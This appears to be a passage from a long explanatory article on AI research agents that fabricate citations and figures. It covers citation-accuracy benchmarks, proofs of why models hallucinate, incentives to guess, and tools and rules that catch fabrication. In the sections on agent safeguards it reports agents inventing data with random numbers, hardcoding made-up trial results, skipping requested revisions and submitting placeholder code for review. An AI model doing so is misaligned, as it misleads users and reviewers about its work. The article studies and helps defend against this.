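Perplexity's deep-research agent scored 90.2%, Grok's 83.6%, Gemini's 81.4% and OpenAI's 78.0%. Scores for models using ordinary search varied much more, from 39.4% for one of Perplexity's models to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's reports had only about ten supported citations each, compared with 111 for Gemini's agent.

Rao and colleagues argue that such tests overestimate reliability because they assume that the links open. Whether they do depends on how the researchers treat dead links. If Du and colleagues counted them as failures, the 81.4% for Gemini needs no correction. If they excluded them, and 18.5% of the links are dead, only about 66% of Gemini's links both work and support the claim. The same calculation for OpenAI's agent gives 70% instead of 78%. These corrected figures are probably somewhat too low, since some of the links will have died after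 the test.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts a dead link as a failure. The ByteDance researchers selected 100 published survey papers and had a language model write a research request to which each survey would be the ideal answer. In July 2025 they gave these requests to the OpenAI and Gemini agents, and to ordinary models with a search tool.

In reports by OpenAI's agent, 78.9% of the statements with a citation matched the cited source, compared with 72.9% in reports by Gemini's agent. Each report contained around 90 such statements, so an average OpenAI report had about 19 mismatches and an average Gemini report had about 26.

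Deep research did better than ordinary search in this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool matched its sources in 59.2% of cases, and o3, the model behind OpenAI's agent, in 31.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues limited the ordinary models to five uses of their tools. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from the link study that deep research makes citations worse in general. Gemini's agent may invent more web addresses but describe the pages it reads more accurately.

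In one mismatch, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers with cameras and linked to a nonexistent page on the academic network ResearchGate. In another, OpenAI's agent correctly described a method for training models to write database queries and cited the right paper, but wrongly credited it to "Kulkarni", who had written a different paper on the same subject.

Li and colleagues also had two Gemini models search the web and vote on whether each uncited statement was correct. The models rated 95.8% of these statements in OpenAI's reports as correct. The figure for cited statements was lower, at 78.9%, because it measured whether the cited page supported the statement, and a true statement can fail that test. Many uncited statements are also probably uncontroversial.

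### Why the tests disagree

The least favourable results come from *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *DeepTRACE* asked public AI systems 303 questions, 168 about contested issues such as alternative energy and 135 from experts in various fields. The results date from August 2025.

Their method compares every statement in an answer with every source the system lists, whether or not the statement cites it. They use the results to calculate citation accuracy, which is the share of citations whose page supports the statement citing it. If four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, it scores 4/7, or 57%. They also calculate the share of unsupported statements, which is the percentage of statements relevant to the question that no listed source supports.

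GPT-5's citation accuracy was 79.1% in deep-research mode and 31.4% with ordinary search. The share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's.

Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%. An average answer had about six citations, of which three or four would have been accurate, and about seven relevant statements, of which almost none would have had any support. Both results can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5's results also look odd, because four different measures came out at exactly 87.5% or its complement, 12.5%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text.

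Their judge was less reliable than the one Du and colleagues used. Its verdicts on whether a source supports a statement correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate agreement. They left out about 15% of the links because their software couldn't read the pages, some of which no longer existed.

The OPPO team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* presents FINDER, a later test that uses the tasks from DeepResearch Bench with longer and more specific instructions. The scores were lower for all three companies.

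| Deep-research agent | DeepResearch Bench, spring 2025 | ReportBench, July 2025 | DeepTRACE, August 2025 | FINDER, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 72.9% | 50.3% or 40.3% | 57.1% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | Not tested | 58.0% | 5.3% |

Perplexity's fall from 90.2% to 5.3% seems more likely to come from a fault in collecting or reading the links than from a real drop in accuracy. The OPPO team attributes the low scores to its more demanding instructions, but it also counts 29 supported citations per Perplexity report. At 5.3% accuracy, that would normally require more than 500 citations per report.

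The choice of judge may also affect the ranking. Gemini ranked above OpenAI in DeepResearch Bench, where a Gemini model judged the citations, but below it in ReportBench and DeepTRACE, where OpenAI's models did. Three comparisons are too few to establish a bias, and the tests also used different questions. Even so, these rankings aren't a sound basis for choosing a product.

OpenAI's results are the most consistent. A little over a fifth of its agent's citations failed in each of three tests, even though the questions and judges differed and the model changed from o3 to GPT-5. Excluding the doubtful results for Perplexity, the three companies' agents had failure rates of about a tenth to a half or more. Even the lower of these rates is several times the 3.5% of hallucinated links that Rao and colleagues found for OpenAI's agent, so testing whether links open would catch only a small part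 of the problem.

### Newer systems

All the systems in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since released newer models. Companies don't disclose when they change these products, so Du and colleagues recorded when they collected each product's reports. A rate measured in April 2025 may have been out of date by that summer.

Rao and colleagues cite a more recent test, DRACO, which was published in February 2026 and is based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas overall. DRACO's graders score reports against detailed criteria, so the 65% isn't a share of correct citations and can't be compared directly with the results from 2025.

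## Why searching does not stop a model from inventing

Systems that search the web still cite works that don't exist and give figures that nobody measured. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Some are based on proofs or experiments, while others are guesses about how commercial products work internally.

### How a model writes a reference

A language model writes a reference one token at a time, as it writes any other text. It produces a surname, matching initials, a year, a title in the style of the field and a journal that publishes that kind of paper. Each choice depends on the text so far and on what the model learned in training. Unless the software gives the model a record to copy, nothing ensures that the reference matches a real publication.

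In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai wrote the dissertation, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but a year that was off by one. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007.

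All three titles suit Kalai's field because models learn a field's usual wording from thousands of examples. The actual title is an arbitrary fact that a model can't work out from that wording.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which has only learned to predict text will make errors of this kind, even if its training text contained no errors at all. They compare answering a question with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do the judging. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false answers. The researchers test this judge on a mixture of half valid and half false answers, and show that

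error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 10% of the answers about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of the answers it gives about birthdays will be wrong.

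For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers also link the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proved a simpler version of this result and gave nonexistent article titles as its first example.

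But references don't fit the result about one-off facts very well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work in *Nature*, points out that a publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other papers' bibliographies. Few references should therefore be one-off facts, yet models often invent references. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which is plausible, but it doesn't test this.

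The proof also covers only the first stage of a model's training. Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and could in principle teach it to decline every question it can't answer.

### Little-known subjects

If models reproduce familiar references better than obscure ones, they should invent more references on subjects with a small literature. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one giving a general overview and the other covering digital treatments.

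More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people worry excessively about a supposed flaw in their appearance. The researchers looked up all 176 references in several databases and checked the named journal issue before calling a reference fabricated.

| Disorder | Fabricated in the general review | Fabricated in the review of digital treatments |
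|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

GPT-4o invented about 6% of its references on depression and almost 30% on each of the other two disorders. The researchers calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. Their calculation treats the references as independent, although all the references in each cell of the table come from a single text. If GPT-4o had written the binge eating review again, the number of invented references might have been five or fifteen.

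Digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder is the most obscure of the six subjects in the table, but GPT-4o invented a smaller share of references there than in the general review of the same disorder, so a narrower question is not always riskier. Linardon and colleagues mention an even smaller experiment by McGowan and colleagues with Google's Bard, in which none of ten references on a broad subject was accurate, while all five on a narrow one had real titles but wrong authors. The evidence supports a link between a small literature and invented references, but the experiments need repeating with more subjects and newer models.

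Even the real references often had wrong details. Among references that included the relevant detail, 38% had a wrong DOI and about 30% a wrong volume or page number, but only about 15% had a wrong title or list of authors. The researchers counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched a publication, so they had already classed references with badly garbled titles as fabricated. The lower error rate for titles and authors is therefore weak evidence that models remember words better than arbitrary numbers.

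### When software copies the reference

Software can prevent invented references by writing them in place of the model. For example, the model could write only the number of a retrieved document, and the software could then print the title and address it stored when it opened the page. The model could no longer make up an address, though it could still choose a document that doesn't support the sentence.

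Rao and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI's deep-research agent may do something similar by limiting its links to pages it visited, which would explain why it had a much lower rate of hallucinated links than Google's agent.

In the Australian review, Deloitte's staff asked a chatbot to "complete" the draft citations. Search would have helped only if the chatbot had looked up each work and copied the record it found.

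### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right about the year of a survey, it scores an average of 0.2 points by answering and none by abstaining. Guessing never lowers a model's score, and raises it on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

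Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the researchers argue that models end up always acting as if they were taking an exam.

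A model that can search can find more of the answers, but when a search fails, the scoring still rewards a guess.

The researchers' remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. They choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

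The result is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). If a model is 20% sure of an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. If an agent filled ten table cells with guesses it was 20% sure of, its expected score would be 2 points under ordinary scoring and −22 under this scheme.

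The higher the penalty, the more confident a model should be before it answers. A penalty of 9 points corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) set penalties of up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave four models a safeguard against guessing. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This works because invented answers tend to vary. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

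| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Wrong answers, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could put them off by a point. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. But it also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the safeguard out.

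### Objections to the guessing argument

The formula correctly shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but not that real models invent things for this reason. A model never trained on benchmark questions could still guess because people guess in the text it learned from.

Experiments that change the reward during training provide better evidence of a cause. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rewarding models only for right answers often makes their confidence less reliable and increases their wrong answers on other kinds of problems. The researchers also had models state their confidence, and subtracted a Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, while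 one given with 20% confidence loses 0.04. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewarding "I don't know" directly. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Together, the two papers suggest that rewards affect how much a model guesses. Their tests used questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, so they don't show how much of the invention in a 40-page report comes from the way models are rewarded.

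Scoring that favours guessing does not seem to be the only reason models guess. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the question, the four models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Evidently they overestimated how often they were right, or answered despite low confidence. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not by itself correct either fault in a model that has already been trained.

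Another difficulty is that developers don't always follow the incentive. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, which suggests that a developer can reduce guessing whenever it is willing to accept a lower score. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming shared benchmarks draws attention away from choices that a company makes on its own.

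The argument also considers single answers that are right, wrong or missing, whereas a report can hedge, give a range or explain why a figure is unavailable. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are a deliberate simplification, and that real users rarely say how sure they want a system to be. Still, graders of research agents can create the same incentive. The weight-gain study with made-up data, for example, outscored runs that ended without a report.

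### A failed search is not proof of absence

An agent can't easily tell from a failed search whether a figure doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody has published the number of nurses who left rural hospitals last year, and that each search would find an existing figure half the time. After one failed search, the probability that the figure exists is still 54%. After three, it is 23%, provided that the searches are independent.

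In practice, repeated searches are often not independent. An agent that searches for "rural nurse turnover" and then for "nurse turnover in rural areas" will get much the same pages, so the second failure adds little information. The material it needs may also be in a database or a paid report that the search engine doesn't cover.

When a search engine can't find the answer, it usually returns the closest matches instead of an empty page. A search for the number of nurses who left a country's rural hospitals might return the figure for its city hospitals, or the rural figure for another country. The agent then has real numbers and real sources on nearly the right subject, which makes it easier to write a convincing sentence and harder to notice that the answer is missing.

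The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Search Engines Never Say No*, in which three smaller models abstained far more often once the search tool reported that it had no answer. This supports the explanation well for the smaller models, but the same message hardly changed how often the strongest models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstained, so the explanation is doubtful for them.

A request can make fabrication more likely by setting how much the model must supply, as a request for a table does by setting the number of cells. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for at least 20 references in every review, although only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder existed. GPT-4o supplied 24 references, of which 13 were real. The request wasn't impossible, because a review can cite more than trials, but it left little room for GPT-4o to report that the literature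 was small. Running the same prompts without a minimum would show how much the minimum contributed to the fabrication.

An agent can also fill out a report by answering a different question from the one the user asked, without saying so. Zhan and colleagues checked whether an agent's research addressed each condition in a user's request at any step. OpenAI's agent missed about 4% of the conditions, while Salesforce's missed 28%. If a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent ignores "full-time", it can return a long list of real vacancies that don't answer the request.

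OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that some questions cannot be answered however well a system searches. It adds that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but an agent whose search has failed has to recognise its uncertainty before it can abstain.

### Memory and retrieved text

When an agent writes its report, the retrieved pages or summaries are in its context window. What it learned in training is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both affect every word it writes, and the finished sentence does not show whether a figure came from the retrieved text or from training.

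A model's memory is often useful for checking what it finds. For example, a model that has learned Portugal's approximate population can detect a misplaced decimal point on a web page. The problem arises when the pages don't contain the answer and the model supplies one from memory, as GPT-5.4 may have done with the results for eblasakimab.

The smaller models in *Search Engines Never Say No* give some idea of how reliable such answers are. If every answer not counted as wrong was right, they gave almost six wrong answers for every right one before the tool reported that it had no answer. The researchers chose questions that the tool couldn't answer, so memory probably does better on ordinary subjects. But an agent has only its memory to rely on when the tool can't answer.

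It is less clear whether models also rely on memory instead of documents that do contain the answer. The agents Zhan and colleagues tested made unsupported claims and left relevant material unused. On a scale from 0 to 1 for ignoring the most valuable evidence, where 1 is the worst, Grok scored 0.48, Perplexity 0.39 and Salesforce 0.10.

These results do not establish that agents ignore evidence because they rely on memory instead. If that were the reason, the agents that ignored the most evidence should also have made the most fabricated claims. Grok did worst on both measures, but Perplexity had the second-worst score for unused evidence and the smallest share of fabricated claims. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with only six systems. An agent can also pass over a good page because it relied on a worse one, without using its memory.

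It is therefore still a conjecture that memory overrides good documents in these agents. Researchers could test it by changing a figure on a page, giving the page to an agent whose model had learned the original figure, and checking which figure appears in the report.

Models can also misread text they are given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes the word as four fragments (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D. Searching for another document would not have helped, because the question already contained everything the model needed.

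### How much search helps

Kalai and colleagues accept that search still helps, citing four studies in which searching or retrieving documents reduced hallucinations. Three of the four date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence that search helps than of how much it helps in current products.

Published fabrication rates are lower for systems that search, but searching may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o invented 20% of its references in the mental health reviews, where the researchers gave it no documents, while the systems in the link study invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The link study counted links rather than full references, and its subjects and most of its models were different too. The choice of model can matter just as much as searching. In an earlier study by Walters and Wilder, which Linardon and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 fabricated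 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% on the same 42 topics.

A fair test has to run the same model with and without the tool. Rao and colleagues did this with their link checker, which removed most of the dead links. This is evidence that looking things up helps, but it doesn't measure the effect of web search, since the models could search in both conditions.

The checker gives a model a definite warning that an address is dead, whereas a search engine returns other pages. But the warning helps only if the model acts on it, and GPT-5 nano often did not.

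Searching for facts can greatly reduce a model's errors, but the model may still guess wrongly when the search doesn't find an answer. Suppose a model without search would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and guess wrongly on the other 50. With search, it finds the answers to 40 of those 50 and guesses at the last ten, with a 20% chance of being right each time. It now makes about eight errors instead of 50.

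All eight are about things the search couldn't find. A client who tries to check them may run much the same searches and also find nothing. He then has to decide whether the agent used a source he can't locate or made the figure up.

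## Checks before a report is published

An editor can run four checks on every cited claim before a report is published. The easiest is a sensible place to start, because the later checks require reading the cited document, which doesn't exist if the reference is fabricated.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Fabricated references | Real works with wrong details |
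| Do the details match the publisher's record? | Altered references | Correct references to works that don't support the claim |
| Does the source support the sentence? | Misattributed claims | Numbers that look right but measure something else |
| Is the figure in the source, with the same meaning? | Invented and misread figures | Errors in the source itself |

### Existence and details

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* recommends the first two checks to lecturers who mark computing dissertations. The lecturer looks up each reference in Crossref, Google Scholar or a similar index, and flags it if the identifier does not resolve or no version of the title appears. According to the paper, this check alone removes most total fabrications. The lecturer then compares the authors, year, journal and page numbers of the remaining references with those in the index.

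Many researchers manage their references with programs such as Zotero and EndNote. *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out that these programs store a fabricated reference alongside real ones without any warning.

Specialised software can do both checks, but it raises many false alarms. *CiteAudit* tested eight systems on references from real manuscripts, of which 467 were false in some detail and 2,889 were correct. GPTZero's checker caught 338 of the false references (72%), well below the 99% that the company claims, and wrongly flagged 1,358 of the correct ones (47%). The researchers' own tool caught 444 (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 (5%). The researchers also chose the test and labelled the references, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

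Tests with artificial errors can be misleading. The researchers made a second collection by altering real references, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its 3,586 correct references. In the manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889 correct references. The researchers argue that the two collections are alike because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both. That comparison leaves out the correct references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% in the altered collection and 47% in the manuscripts.

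These rates determine how much checking is left for a person. In the ENISA report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. At the rates of the *CiteAudit* tool, a check would have flagged about 25 of them along with 24 correct footnotes, leaving an editor 49 to look at. At GPTZero's rates, it would have flagged about 238 footnotes and missed seven of the wrong ones.

A reference may be real even if a database search doesn't find it. Denny and colleagues looked up 904 titles in the database Semantic Scholar and found no match for 239. After repeated searches by hand, they confirmed only 30 hallucinated references in their whole study.

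A chatbot shouldn't be the final check on whether references are real. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* offers a prompt that asks a chatbot to mark each reference as existing, with a link, or as not found. The link is essential, because *CiteAudit* found that chatbots don't reliably search even when told to. Without a link that somebody can open, the chatbot's confirmation may be another guess.

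### Support for the claim

The third check takes longer because somebody has to read the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that does part of this work for reviewers of scientific papers. It extracts each sentence with a citation, checks the reference in three databases, downloads the cited paper and looks for relevant passages. It then labels the claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to judge. The tool typically takes 11 minutes per manuscript.

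The tool often can't get the cited paper. It found the full text of 58% of 992 references. The share ranged from 86% in computer science and physics to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. Consultants cite more government documents, which are usually free, but they also cite market research that only subscribers can read.

The tool agreed with a human annotator on about 71% of the claims in eight manuscripts. Most disagreements were harmless, since the tool chose "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". But nearly all the claims in these manuscripts were sound, so the result is little evidence of how well the tool catches bad ones.

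A collection of biomedical citations with known errors is a better test. The tool judged 72% of them correctly when Mocan and colleagues supplied the relevant passages, and around 60% when an earlier version had to find the passages itself. Both figures overstate the tool's accuracy because they count "partially supported" as "supported".

With some paywalled papers, the tool read only the free first pages and reported that the source didn't support the claim. An editor who trusted this verdict would delete a sound sentence. The eleven reviewers who tried the tool said they would re-check such verdicts, so a false "supported" verdict is probably the greater danger, because it gives nobody a reason to look again. The tool is most useful for finding the passage a person should read.

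### The figure itself

Searching a document for a number is easy to automate, but a match doesn't show that the claim is correct. The news site iAfrica wrote that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged the Australian government. Both numbers are in the Associated Press's article about the refund, but each is the whole fee, one in US dollars and the other in Australian dollars. A program that only looked for matching digits would have missed the error.

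A text search of the cited source can miss a correct figure, for example because the author rounded it or calculated it from two others, or because the source's table is an image. A person therefore has to find the table and compare its unit, year and population with those in the report. The author should supply the calculation for any figure that was calculated. If a figure has no reference, the editor can only ask the author where it came from.

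### Safeguards inside an agent

Developers can also build checks into the agent, so that some fabrications never reach an editor. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 incidents from four systems that the researchers' group had built to analyse environmental data. In one session, an agent wrote a literature review with 21 DOIs, seven of which had not appeared in any of its search results. Some contained formatting errors that the researchers attribute to the model's training data.

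Their software now compares every DOI in an agent's output with the sources the agent retrieved, and stops the run if one doesn't match. This is stricter than checking whether the work exists, because a model can recall a real DOI from training. Some of the seven DOIs may have been real, but the agent had no basis for citing them because it hadn't retrieved any of them in that session.

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks code for invented data before running it. When a download failed, some agents had filled variables named after climate models with random numbers. To prevent this, a program breaks the code down into its individual operations and checks where each variable gets its values. If a variable with a climate model's name gets them from a random-number generator, the program blocks the code. The researchers added such checks because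 instructions in the prompt hadn't been enough to prevent meaningless analyses.

The group also changed what happens when a tool fails. In early versions of one system, tools that couldn't reach their source supplied made-up climate data with high confidence and cited real datasets. These tools must now report the failure and name what is missing. In another system, an update broke the literature search, but the software recorded "no relevant documents found" each time, so the agent couldn't tell whether the search had failed or had found nothing relevant.

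A clear failure message may not stop a model from answering, since the strongest models in *Search Engines Never Say No* rarely abstained even after receiving one. If the archive returns an error during a dataset search, CMIP-Forge prevents the agent from continuing with made-up details.

### What such rules miss

Each rule catches only the pattern its developers thought of. GPT-5.4 wrote the trial results for eblasakimab directly into its code, so a rule about random-number generators would not have caught them. Kuznetsov and colleagues also recommend flagging results that an agent writes directly into code, but code checks don't cover numbers in ordinary sentences. In a reply to a user, one of their systems gave an inland city's distance from the coast as "approximately 392 kilometres", which was roughly right but wasn't in any of the system's data.

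Rules about missing sources don't help when an agent misuses real data. One system calculated future climate change by subtracting a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection. Both datasets were genuine, but the difference also included the model's bias, which the system presented as warming. An external reviewer caught the mistake.

For more than two years, another system mixed up latitude and longitude when searching for local wildlife. When the search returned a deep-sea fish for a question about an inland garden, the language model generated the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". People who casually reviewed such answers repeatedly accepted them.

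CMIP-Forge also has other language models review the agent's work. In the researchers' experiments, the agent sometimes did not make the revisions the reviewers requested, or submitted placeholder code for review.

Nobody has measured how much these rules reduce fabrication. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the incidents to illustrate types of failure, and they warn readers not to calculate rates from them. They cite one controlled test in which agents solved 82% of hydrology tasks at the first attempt when restricted to validated tools, and about 5% when they wrote their own code. But the test had only seven tasks, and it measured whether the agents analysed data correctly rather than whether they cited sources honestly.

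### How many references to check

An editor without time for every reference can check a random sample. If a report has N references, K of them false, and the editor checks n, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n references from N. The approximation is close when the sample is a small part of the list.

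With 26 wrong footnotes among 492, the chance that a single footnote is sound is 466/492, or 94.7%. The chance that 20 random footnotes are all sound is about 33%, so the editor finds at least one error about two times in three. The chance falls quickly if there are fewer errors:

| False references among 492 | 20 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 12% | 28% | 50% |
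| 10 | 34% | 66% | 90% |
| 26 | 67% | 94% | Over 99% |

A spot check will therefore usually miss fabricated references if a long report contains only a few. The editor would have to check 311 of the 492 references to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three fabricated ones, so it would make more sense to check them all.

If 20 randomly chosen references all prove sound, that is good evidence that the bibliography isn't mostly invented, but it doesn't rule out dozens of errors. Even if one in seven references were false, a sample of 20 would include none of the false ones about 5% of the time.

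The formula holds only if the editor recognises every false reference she checks. If she misses half of them, perhaps because she only tests whether the link opens, her chance of finding at least one of the 26 falls from 67% to about 40%.

Short bibliographies are much easier to check. According to iAfrica, the civil rights group Article One identified at least six hallucinations among the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy. Checking 20 sources at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six, and one person could have looked up all 67 in a day.

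An editor can do better than a random sample by first checking references that have no link or identifier, such as the books attributed to Crawford in Deloitte's Australian report. If any reference is fabricated, she should check the rest, because whatever produced it probably produced others.

### Why reviewers miss invented references

Scientific conferences and archives provide the best evidence on human review. Three to five experts review each paper submitted to NeurIPS, but the 100 fabricated citations that Ansari analysed had survived this process in 53 accepted papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

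Review removes some of these papers. The moderators rejected a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, and *HalluCitation Matters* found signs that reviewers in computational linguistics do the same. But the moderators and reviewers may not have noticed the references. Zhao and colleagues think such papers tend to have other faults too, and those may be what they noticed instead.

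Plausible fabricated references are hard to notice because they contain what an expert expects, such as the names of real researchers in the field. Expertise helps mainly when a detail seems odd, as when Chris Rudge thought a cited book didn't sound like Crawford's work.

Time is another obstacle. Mocan and colleagues say that reviewers rarely check whether sources support the claims, because of deadlines and heavy workloads. Checking 492 footnotes at three minutes each would take almost 25 hours. Six of the eleven reviewers who tried the team's tool said they often look at cited sources, but the group was small, and often looking at sources doesn't mean checking all of them.

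None of this evidence comes from an experiment in which people reviewed AI drafts under time pressure. Researchers could test this by planting ten false references in a report and giving some reviewers an hour and others two days. They could also tell half of each group that AI had written the draft. Until then, the effect of time pressure is a reasonable inference from cases such as Deloitte's Australian review, where the last comments and corrections had to fit into a few days.

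### What governments now require

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contracting templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the first report of false citations in Deloitte's health plan. It revised its bidding documents and submission forms on 15 January 2026. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the new wording. Bidders must declare "all intended uses" of AI or machine learning in the work they would deliver. The province can assess the risks before or after awarding the contract, and suppliers must restrict or disable AI functions at the province's request.

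Barry Petten, the minister responsible, says the province may also approve, deny or modify a supplier's use of AI, and audit it. The 2023 contract for the health plan had no provisions on AI, according to the Canadian Press article *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*.

The province already had a general AI policy when it published the plan. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), dated 17 April, applies to contractors, consultants and vendors as well as employees. The new bidding template makes a supplier's work subject to this policy, so companies now learn about it before they bid. The province's general procurement rules, updated in March 2026, have no separate section on AI but allow the suspension of a supplier's right to bid.

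The federal government has made a similar change. In December 2025, a spokesperson for its procurement department said suppliers must now identify any use of AI in advance, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025). Another department, which had hired Deloitte to advise it on using AI, said its contracts for reports include conditions on AI. Neither statement covers what happens if a supplier starts using a new tool halfway through the work.

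Among the other provinces, Alberta asks companies to explain how they use AI and to keep careful records in case of an audit. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia require transparency in IT contracts, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia have no provisions.

An advance declaration of AI use covers only the uses a firm has planned, so it misses an employee who turns to a chatbot close to the deadline. In Australia, the department had approved Deloitte's use of AI only for code analysis, and the false footnotes came from other tools.

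### Disclosure, repayment and source files

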